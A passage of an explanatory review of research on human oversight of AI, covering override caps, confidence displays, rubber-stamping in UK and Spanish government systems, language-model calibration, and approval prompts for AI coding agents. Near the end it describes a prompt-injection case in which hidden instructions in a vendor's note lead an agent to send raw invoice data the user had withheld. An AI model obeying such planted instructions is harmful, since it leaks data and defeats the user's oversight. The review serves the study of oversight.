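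The second experiment, with 479 people, tested a more efficient way to allocate time. One group had 25 seconds per student when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. They did no better than a group that had 17.5 seconds for every student. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, the two groups were right 37.5% and 36.4% of the time. Another group had the same uneven times but also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high", and they were right in 43.8% of those cases. No group saw the labels without the uneven times, so the labels alone may explain the higher accuracy.

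People who had no AI were right in 61.8% of the same cases. People who had it did much worse, even with the most successful combination of time and labels. They had some reason to trust the AI, because Rastogi and colleagues had told them it was 85% accurate when it was right about 60% of the time. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group.

Without the labels, people who had long waits only for the doubtful cases agreed with the AI on 84% of the confident ones, compared with 88% for people with constant times. The researchers suspect the long waits made the AI seem worse than it was. A forced pause that appears only for risky requests might likewise change how people treat requests without one.

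### Letting people adjust the answer

A reviewer who can only approve or reject must either accept the flaw in a recommendation they think is nearly right or discard the whole thing. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) studied what happens when people can make a small correction instead. It addressed people's refusal to use algorithms that forecast better than they do, which is the opposite problem to rubber-stamping.

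In their first study, 288 people estimated how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. A statistical model made forecasts from the same nine facts about each student and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, people in three of the four groups chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

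The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In the third study, 47% of people chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2 percentiles and 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10. Those allowed to move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by only 5 on average.

People performed better when they could adjust the model's output by a limited amount than when they could not adjust it or could adjust it freely. When they could not adjust it, many rejected the model and made larger errors on their own. People who could adjust it freely moved further from it, and in the fourth study those offered unlimited adjustment made larger errors than those offered limited adjustment.

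These studies do an unusually good job of separating the effect of limiting people's answers from the effect of effort. In the first three, participants entered their own forecasts even if they had chosen to use the model, so rejecting it took no extra work. Under those conditions, people given an all-or-nothing choice rejected the model too often. The same choice might lead people to accept too many plans when rejecting one means an hour of manual work.

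The studies are limited as evidence about scrutiny. People chose whether to use the model for a whole set of forecasts at once, whereas a reviewer decides case by case. Dietvorst and colleagues also measured the use of the model and the accuracy of the forecasts, without planting errors for people to catch. Some of the benefits they found could worry a supervisor. In the fourth study, people who had been able to adjust the model in a first round of forecasts were more satisfied with the process and lost less confidence after seeing how far off the forecasts had been. For the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of people who had not been able to adjust it. An "edit" button may therefore make reviewers feel more in control than their editing justifies.

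*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) raises a similar concern. When people had to hand over a decision completely, 66% preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human adviser. Keeping a human in the loop increased that share by 7 percentage points but made the decisions less accurate.

### Two overrides per machine

*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on how much freedom to give people who override an algorithm. The 553 participants worked at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines and sells about 4,000 products. An AI decided how much of each product to put in each machine. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of three rules: no overrides, free overrides, or at most two reductions per machine.

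| Compared with no overrides | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm found |

Holding less stock saves money as long as customers can still buy what they want. Workers with free overrides removed some stock that would have sold. Workers with the cap achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in inventory without hurting sales, because they chose better products to override. The gains were largest among experienced workers.

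The cap limited how many times workers could reduce the AI's figure, but didn't change their options for each product. A worker allowed only two reductions has to choose the figures that are most clearly too high, which Zhao and colleagues describe as selective filtering. Workers may have looked harder, or they may have looked just as hard and dropped their weaker objections. Sales figures can't distinguish the two. Without a cap, workers may also have made some reductions to save effort rather than because they expected lower demand, since putting fewer items in a machine is less work.

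Dietvorst and colleagues had less success with a cap on the number of changes. When people could change 10 of 20 forecasts as much as they liked, they made large changes and did not consistently do better than people who couldn't change any. That cap was much looser, since it let people change half of the forecasts. Their participants also had no information that the model lacked, while someone who visits a vending machine may know that the office next door has just closed. The researchers note that large adjustments can help when people know something important that the algorithm doesn't.

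A hard cap on overrides would be reckless for dangerous actions. If an agent proposes three harmful commands in one session, its supervisor needs to be able to stop all three. The vending-machine result applies to many small decisions in which an unnecessary override does about as much harm as a missed one. It is also a reason not to judge supervision by the number of overrides, because workers who could override freely had worse sales than those who couldn't override at all.

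### Editing, grading, asking and deferring

None of these experiments cleanly tests the approve-or-reject format. A clean test would show every reviewer the same recommendation and evidence at the same moment, then let some only approve or reject while others could edit, grade, ask a question or pass the case on.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | What people could answer |
|---|---|---|
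| Buçinca and colleagues | When the advice appeared | Choices from two menus |
| Fogliato and colleagues | When the advice appeared | Present or absent, a likelihood, a request for a second opinion |
| Kokje and colleagues | When and whether the advice appeared | Same person or different people |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Time, and a confidence label | Pass or fail |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | How far people could change a forecast | A number |
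| Zhao and colleagues | Whether and how often workers could override | A change to the stock level |

An approve-or-reject choice limits reviewers less when the question has only two possible answers. Someone who rejects "these photographs show the same man" has also given the correct alternative, that they show different men, if the claim is wrong, but rejecting a 30-step plan indicates only that something in it is wrong. The face-matching and pass-or-fail experiments therefore provide little evidence about what reviewers lose when they can only approve or reject a plan.

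Some of the loss from offering only two options can be calculated. Suppose that approving a bad action costs $100, rejecting a good one costs $20, and the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the action is bad. Approving has an expected cost of 0.1 × $100 = $10 and rejecting has an expected cost of 0.9 × $20 = $18, so the reviewer should approve. If a third button let the reviewer pay $5 to ask a colleague who could settle the matter, asking would be the best choice whenever the chance of a bad action was between 5% and 75%. With only two buttons, a reviewer with a 10% doubt approves, and the log shows the same answer as for a reviewer with no doubt, whereas a graded rating would at least record the difference.

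It is unclear whether people would use a third button well. The radiologists could ask for a second opinion, and did so for about 1% of findings. In another of the face-matching experiments, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could press a key for a score showing how similar it judged the two faces to be. They asked for the score on 20% of pairs when the verdict was wrong and 12% when it was right, so they seem to have had some sense of when to doubt it. But after asking for the score, they followed the AI less often and made more mistakes on the pairs where it was right. Kokje and colleagues think that people asked because they were already sceptical, and that a number without an explanation gave them no reason to change their minds.

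### When rejecting takes more work

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which case an official should consider next and for what action. The official accepts the recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests. According to the documents, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that this pushes busy officials towards accepting. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes a formal complaint from August 2025, which alleges that migrants appear to face automated decisions without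 adequate human review.

The Home Office describes the system differently in ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator. The department says it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations, and checks a random sample of data each year. Accepting a recommendation also has no effect until the official enters the action in the main casework system. The regulator accepted this account, but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret and did not test how carefully officials read the recommendations.

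The two accounts are compatible because rejecting takes more work on the IPIC screen, while accepting leads to more work afterwards. An official who wants to clear a list quickly might accept everything to avoid typing reasons, or might reject a recommendation that would start long casework. The longer period for changing a rejection gives managers more time to turn a "no" into a "yes", but it also makes a rejection less final, which could encourage an unsure official to reject.

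The effect of requiring a written reason for rejection is more predictable. The reviewer in the earlier example, who has just two buttons and loses $100 by approving a bad action and $20 by rejecting a good one, should reject whenever the chance of a bad action is above 17%. If a rejection also requires an explanation that takes about five minutes and costs $16 of the reviewer's time, the threshold rises to 30%. Reviewers who put the chance of a bad action between 17% and 30% will now approve. They also have less reason to look for problems, since a check is useful only if it could lead them to reject.

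Asking for an explanation is still useful because it shows designers where the tool goes wrong and may discourage careless overrides, as the cap did for the vending-machine workers. But it adds work to every rejection, including the clearly justified ones, whereas the cap let workers make their two best objections without extra work. An agency could get much of the same information by asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances and rejections, so that neither answer would be systematically easier.

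### The 95% figure in Spain

Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will do so again. They complete a questionnaire about the assaults, the aggressor and the victim's circumstances, and a formula turns the answers into a risk score. Officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, an outside audit by Eticas, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases and that the woman's police protection depends on the result. Eticas concludes that, in practice, the system makes the decision.

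The figure has an uncertain history. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data. Officials also gave the New York Times a figure of about 95%, in a report preserved by the AI Incident Database. These may be separate measurements or one old number repeated.

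Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't prove that officers are inattentive, just as a high approval rate doesn't prove that an agent's users are. Officers could keep 95% of scores and still raise every one that was too low. Unlike most approval screens, VioGén also calculates its score from the officers' own answers. An officer who has just recorded that the aggressor used a weapon and that the victim is pregnant will seldom be surprised by the result, so we would expect officers to agree with the score often even if they think carefully about every case.

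Effort may still play a part. If a higher score commits the police to more protection, raising a score gives them more work than keeping it. The 95% figure can't show how often this influences officers.

The outcomes are alarming, but they don't settle the question either. About 14% of women with a "low" score later reported being harmed again, as did about 8% of those with a "negligible" one. That could mean that officers failed to correct bad scores, or that "low" is a poor name for a 14% risk. In a judicial review of 98 homicides, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low. We can't interpret that figure without knowing how common such scores are. If 80% of all assessed women had them, the remaining women would have been about three times as likely to be killed as those with negligible or low scores. The score would then be separating higher risks from lower ones, even though most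 of the women killed had been rated negligible or low.

Spain's interior ministry defended VioGén by saying that it is based on 600,000 real cases, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. That is an argument for the formula's quality, but it doesn't show whether officers examine the results. A direct test would be to have a second officer assess a sample of the same cases without seeing the score. If the second officer often judged the risk to be higher and could point to evidence in the file, that would suggest the 95% reflects rubber-stamping.

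### Evidence for the three views

The meal experiment is encouraging for people who want to protect the reviewer's attention. Participants could find the right ingredient, stopped using that ability when a wrong suggestion appeared, and partly recovered it when the screen slowed them down. The radiologists also fit this view in one respect, because those who saw the flags from the start spent about as long on each dog, on average, as those who diagnosed first. They don't seem to have been following the AI to finish sooner.

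Another part of the radiology results fits the cost-benefit account better. When a flagged finding was not critical, radiologists recorded it 76% of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 65% if they diagnosed first. For critical findings, which needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists seem to have relied on the flags where a mistake mattered less, though Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their other results. The cost-benefit account also predicts that requiring a written reason for rejections will increase approvals, but neither government case provides the comparison needed to test that.

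The vending-machine experiment gives some support to the developers' plan to use human judgement on fewer decisions. But the workers in the experiment chose which decisions to contest, whereas in the developers' systems a model selects which requests a person sees.

Green points out that policies on human oversight condemn rubber-stamping but offer no standard for telling when oversight is meaningful. He adds that officials often make decisions worse by overriding algorithms, so an agency can't answer his objection by showing that its staff reject many recommendations. A decide-first screen could help even if it didn't improve accuracy, because it records what officials would have decided alone. Once the agency learns which decisions were right, it can check whether officials' changes of mind improved the results.

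## Does showing the AI's confidence help people override the right cases?

A confidence display shows the AI's own estimate of how likely each recommendation is to be right, which could help a reviewer who can't check everything choose which ones to check. People who see the estimate change how readily they follow the AI, but few experiments have found that their decisions improve. This is partly because the display describes only the AI, while a good override also depends on what the reviewer knows.

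### Calibration and ranking

A calibrated AI is right on 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence, and similarly for every other number. Suppose an AI handles 100 cases. It is right on 95% of the easier 50 and 65% of the harder 50, or 80% overall. It could show its confidence in several ways:

| Stated on the easier 50 | Stated on the harder 50 | Calibrated? | Shows which cases to doubt? |
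|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | Yes | No |
| 99% | 90% | No | Yes |
| 99% | 99% | No | No |

If the AI is right 80% of the time overall, a display that always shows 80% is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the reviewer no reason to look at one case before another. Showing 99% for the recommendations more likely to be right and 90% for the rest would overstate the AI's accuracy, but the reviewer could still tell which cases to look at first.

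Researchers measure the two properties separately. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It is zero for the calibrated displays and 14.5 percentage points for the display that shows 99% and 90%. AUROC, a ranking score, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Both displays that separate the easier cases from the harder ones score about 0.73.

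### Doubting the AI without a better answer

Now suppose a reviewer sees the calibrated 95% and 65%, accepts the AI's answers on the easier cases and takes over the harder ones, as the display seems to recommend. If the reviewer is 70% accurate on both, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 82.5%. If the reviewer still averages 70% but is 80% accurate on the easier cases and 60% on the harder ones, overall accuracy falls to 77.5%. This happens because the reviewer finds the same cases hard as the AI does and is less accurate than the AI on them.

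In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 participants to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants then chose between their own prediction and an AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

When participants couldn't see the AI's confidence, they switched to the AI about equally often whatever its confidence was. Showing it made them switch much more often when the AI was over 80% confident, even in a version where they had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction. But their final accuracy did not improve. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The AI was more accurate at every level of confidence, so participants who doubted it had no better judgment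 to use instead. When the AI was highly confident, they usually agreed with it already, so the extra trust changed few answers.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that confidence displays would help more if people had information the AI lacked. They told some participants that the AI had no access to one of the eight facts, marital status, but this made no clear difference, perhaps because one extra fact was too small an advantage.

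### Confidence that fits the person's own evidence

An AI's confidence can be calibrated on average across everyone who sees a given number and still fit badly with the evidence an individual reviewer has. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black, and said how sure they were. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise their guess.

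Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI but saw different samples of cards. One group saw a fair sample. Another saw a sample that exaggerated how far the pile differed from the AI's figure. The third saw a sample that hid this difference, with too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's figure and too many when it was less red. Players in this group could therefore feel surest of red when they should have been more doubtful.

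When players' first guess was the worse one, the first two groups switched to the better guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the third group. When the researchers adjusted the AI's numbers for how confident the third group's players tended to be, the improvement was only about 2 points.

The same researchers had already proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that calibration alone can't rule this out. For some decisions, any policy of trusting the AI more as its confidence rises is worse than the best available policy, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. A company therefore can't show that a display works by testing the AI alone. It also has to test the display with people who see the same evidence real reviewers will see. That evidence may be slanted in ordinary use too, since an agent often selects the files and snippets that its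 reviewer sees.

### Breast-cancer diagnosis

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) studied 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten at a time. They worked alone at first, then with diagnoses from an AI that was 81% accurate. Later rounds added the AI's probability for each diagnosis, and then the suspected location of the tumour.

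When the AI showed confidence below 90%, clinicians trusted it less (by 0.16 on a five-point scale), agreed with it less (by 0.19) and took longer than in the round where it gave only a diagnosis. Confidence of 90% or more had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time, although according to the paper's abstract, high confidence substantially increased trust.

The abstract also says that high confidence led to overreliance and reduced accuracy, but the published figures are hard to interpret. In the table, a drop of 1.5 percentage points on high-confidence images is significant (p = 0.02), while a drop of 8.7 points on low-confidence images is not (p = 0.68). For that to be correct, the first estimate would have to be about 30 times as precise as the second, but the two are about equally precise on the other three measures. Two of the entries were probably swapped, and the table doesn't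 show whether the 8.7-point drop belongs to the high- or low-confidence images.

The study's design also makes the cause of the extra caution uncertain. Images on which an AI has low confidence are probably harder for clinicians too, so clinicians might have taken longer over these images even without seeing the AI's confidence. Everyone completed the rounds in the same order, so practice and tiredness could also have affected the comparison.

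### Numbers adjusted to how people read them

Developers can improve an AI's calibration after training by comparing its stated probabilities with what happened and adjusting them to match. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether people respond to this improvement. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acting as loan officers rated each application, saw the AI's estimated probability that the borrower would repay, and could then revise their rating.

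Calibration reduced the average gap between stated and actual probabilities from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. People's decisions followed the calibrated forecasts no more closely than the uncalibrated ones. This isn't very surprising, because people answered on a five-point scale, where a change of a few percentage points rarely justifies a different answer.

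Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated probabilities using Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The researchers compensated by making the displayed numbers more extreme. Their formula displays a calibrated 80% as 94% and 20% as 13%. In both experiments, people's decisions followed the forecasts significantly more closely with this adjustment than with calibration alone. Their reported trust in the AI didn't change.

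But following the forecasts more closely improves decisions only if the forecasts are better than people's own judgment. Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between forecasts and decisions, but didn't report whether the loan officers approved better loans. The adjustment could also mislead reviewers who take numbers literally. A reviewer who saw 94% would expect six errors in 100 cases but get 20.

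### The AI's confidence rubs off

To decide whether to override the AI, reviewers have to compare its confidence with their own. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that when people see the AI's confidence, their own confidence changes. Their 270 participants made 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then another 40 alone, and said how sure they were each time. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also 80%.

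Participants' average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, falling for some who had been more confident than the AI and rising for some who had been less confident. The shift persisted, in weaker form, when they went back to working alone. The shift occurred even in a version where participants only watched the AI decide. Telling participants after each case whether they had been right reduced the shift, with no clear effect remaining in the last stage. Every group worked with the AI, though, so the experiment can't show how much people's confidence would have changed through practice alone.

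This harmed most participants because they were less accurate than the AI. On their own they were right 64% of the time, and about three-quarters of them were already overconfident, though less confident than the AI. Moving their confidence towards 80% made them more overconfident. Before they saw the AI, the more confident participants were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17). While they worked with the AI and afterwards, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from zero.

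Among people who received the AI's advice, those whose confidence was furthest from their accuracy also rejected more of its correct predictions. Someone who is right on 60% of hard cases but feels 80% sure will override an AI whose displayed confidence is 65%, and will do worse than the AI would have. The display gives this person an accurate figure for the AI, but it also raises their confidence in themselves, which makes them worse at judging when to override it.

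Similarly, Rosbach and colleagues found that the pathology experts in their study who were surer of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt surer when working with the AI relied on it more.

### Learning to correct a misleading signal

If an AI regularly shows 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time, people may learn to discount its confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was most common. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. Each person saw one kind of confidence signal for 50 trials and learned after each trial whether the AI had been right.

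| AI's confidence signal | People's accuracy, trials 1–10 | People's accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

At first, people who saw the overconfident signal accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19%, about the same as people who saw the standard signal. The reversed signal was much harder to learn to use, and 44% of the people who saw it never did. They mostly came to ignore the AI's confidence, which was better than believing it but meant they didn't use a signal that was as informative as the others.

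So people can learn to correct for exaggerated confidence if it is still higher when the AI is more likely to be right, at least in conditions as exceptionally good as these. The AI was wrong half the time, feedback was immediate, and someone who used the confidence signal perfectly could have been right on 97% of trials. Each person saw about 25 errors in about nine minutes. A reviewer whose AI is wrong in 2% of cases would need about 1,250 recommendations to see as many, and would have to learn about each mistake soon afterwards. An employer could speed this up by having reviewers practise on past cases whose outcomes are known.

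### When confidence hardly affects the decision

The experiments with income and dots gave people little information besides the AI's answer and its confidence. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced trivia players in 24 competitive matches. In one part of each match, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving its final answer.

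Confidence only weakly predicted whether teams switched. Gor and colleagues used recordings of the matches to note what players mentioned when they revised an answer. Players mentioned agreement between the AIs in 55% of these decisions, their own knowledge of the subject in 35% and the confidence scores in only 2.2%. They may have taken in the scores without mentioning them, but they had good reason to give them little weight, because confidence was close to useless for telling who was right when the team and the AIs disagreed. Different people had built the AI teammates, so 90% from one could mean something quite different from 90% from another. In one case, one of a team's AI teammates was 95% confident of the answer the players had already given, and the other was 80% confident of a different answer. The players correctly switched to the second answer because the AI that gave it had cited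 the wording of the question.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared showing people probabilities with giving them other kinds of help. In one experiment, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
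|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its answer, but they also rejected more of its right answers, so they did no better overall. Designs that ask people to decide before seeing the AI's answer often involve the same trade-off. People who saw the AI's explanation did much better at both correcting its mistakes and keeping its right answers, presumably because they could test its argument against the question.

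On visual puzzles, however, people were most accurate when shown probabilities (60.5%) and corrected the smallest share of mistakes when shown explanations from a language model (16%), but the differences between kinds of help weren't statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and used the person's answer otherwise. They did this afterwards with the same people's answers, so the figure may be optimistic. Even so, people don't seem to have made full use of the information in the probabilities.

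People's own confidence seems to matter more than the AI's. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. Each extra point was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

### Numbers, words and colours

These experiments displayed the AI's confidence in different formats. Zhang and colleagues gave frequencies out of ten, Rezaeian and colleagues gave percentages, and Cohen and colleagues gave a probability for every option. Rastogi and colleagues used the words "low" and "high" in their student-grading task. Each format was used with a different task and a different AI, so comparing results across the experiments can't show which format works best.

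Veterinary radiologists who saw the red triangles from the start recorded findings just above the 60% threshold far more often than findings just below it, although percentages would have shown the two sets as almost identical. A colour or word is quicker to read than a percentage, but it can make a small difference in confidence cause a large difference in behaviour, and whoever sets the threshold decides where that happens.

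*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of design guidance, recommends showing confidence as a number where people expect statistics, such as in forecasts, and otherwise as a category or a suggestion for what to do. This is sensible advice for making a display understandable. "Check the date range" is more useful to a reviewer than "72%" if the AI can identify which part of its answer is doubtful.

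### A hypothesis about haste

People under a deadline may read the confidence number instead of the evidence, because reading "96%" is much faster than reading a plan. None of the experiments above varied both a confidence display and a deadline, so this remains a hypothesis. Rastogi and colleagues came closest, but they set minimum waiting times rather than deadlines.

There is some indirect support for the idea that people read the AI's confidence instead of other evidence when they are short of time. Time pressure makes people search less of the evidence. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) suggests that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking concentrate on the AI's prediction, and that its confidence reinforces this. A deadline might make other people do the same. But raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tended to take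 longer over each task when they saw an AI's confidence, so the number doesn't always replace other reading.

Time pressure could also make a confidence display more useful. Someone with ten minutes for 20 recommendations can spend most of it on the three the AI is least sure of. An experiment could test which happens by giving people a short or long time limit, with or without the AI's confidence, and planting errors at both high and low stated confidence. If hurried people rely on the number instead of checking the evidence, the display should make them open the evidence less often and miss more of the high-confidence errors. If they use the number to decide where to spend their time, they should also catch more of the low-confidence errors.

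### How reliable is a language model's stated confidence?

Many AI systems that now need supervision are language models, which can state their confidence in words or numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on questions ranging from science trivia to logic puzzles. The models' average confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were right, so someone who trusted their confidence would have expected 12 errors per 100 answers instead of the actual 21.

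The models were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For guesses that had to be within one year, their average estimate was 34%, but the true chance was just under 10%. This pattern is unhelpful for supervisors, who most need an accurate warning on the hard cases. Models trained to reason at length had an average calibration error of 4 points on this test, compared with 15 for the others.

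*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Models were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newest, so a company that updates its model should test the confidence display again. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure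 calibration alone.

Those tests measure confidence in a finished answer. An agent that proposes a long task has to predict whether it will succeed, which is harder. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, with its estimate for each. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained.

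| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 open problems, but it solved nine. The stated chances were far too high in every row. The researchers' selection method may have made this worse, because choosing problems that the model rates as promising will include many it has misjudged. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 24% of the problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance and 7% of the rest.

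On this evidence, a language model's confidence is often good enough for deciding what to check first, but not for deciding what to leave unchecked, unless someone has compared it with actual results on the same kind of work.

### Directing scrutiny or licensing acceptance

Showing the AI's confidence can make people more likely to accept its recommendations or more careful about them. In the income task, it mostly increased acceptance, because people followed the AI more when its confidence was high and behaved much as before when it was moderate. The clinicians became more careful when confidence was low, though the difficulty of the images may explain some of that.

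Suppose again that an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous. A reviewer who skims them all and catches half of the dangerous ones stops 10. Now suppose a display marks 100 actions as doubtful. The reviewer studies those, catches 80% of the dangerous ones among them and approves the other 900 unread. If the marked actions include 15 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops 12. If they include only 10, the reviewer stops 8, fewer than without the display. The display helps only if it marks at least 13 of the 20 dangerous actions. A company can test whether it marks enough of them by planting errors before adopting it, and should include some errors to which the AI assigns high confidence.

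High confidence can justify skipping a check only if the number is accurate near the top of the scale. For the reviewer whose 40-second check costs $2 and finds 60% of errors, each of which would cost $100, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 3.3%. That reviewer should therefore skip the check when the display shows 97% or more. But if the AI is right only 93% of the time when it shows 98%, each skipped check saves $2 of the reviewer's time and loses an average of $4.20 to errors the check would have caught. The same five-point gap would hardly matter at 60%, because the reviewer would check either way.

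Showing low confidence can prompt closer review only if the reviewer can act on it. A warning does little for someone with ten seconds and no access to the evidence, unless they can reject the recommendation without reading it, get more time, or pass it to someone who knows more. If the display nearly always shows high confidence, it doesn't help reviewers choose which cases to check, and may just reassure them.

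Confidence displays pose another difficulty with agents, because confidence in an answer is different from confidence that the user would want an action. An agent can show 99% confidence that a command will delete a folder, and be right, even though the user meant to keep the folder.

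## Do people catch dangerous actions in AI agents' approval prompts?

People working with an AI coding agent stopped only about one in seven of the commands planted in Anthropic's experiment. They may have quit reading the requests after many harmless ones, failed to understand the command, or wanted to get on with their work. These causes usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

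### How a prompt differs from advice

In most experiments on AI advice, the participant's only task is to judge the advice, whereas an approval prompt interrupts someone who is trying to do something else. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a code reviewer checks finished work and can return to it later. Someone approving an action has to predict, often in the middle of a task, the effect of an action that hasn't happened yet and may never show up in the code. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

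Many approval requests are hard to understand. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a user told Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked to run a script that checks whether the file exists, stops with an error if it doesn't, and otherwise replaces the word and searches the file for both the old and new words. One of the possible answers would also have let Codex make later edits with the same tool without asking. Short commands can be just as unclear. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

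Other requests look harmless because the danger lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and the prompt doesn't show what is in the file.

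### Habituation before AI agents

People respond less to things they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when users click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Hossain and colleagues summarise some of the research on software permission requests, which long predate AI agents. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people paid attention to, or understood, the permissions that phone apps requested at installation. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept a consent dialog by rule of thumb when it looks like standard text they have seen before.

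Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings was more encouraging, finding that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2015 brain-imaging study in which people habituated less to warnings that changed their appearance. This suggests that indifference to security isn't the only reason people ignore warnings.

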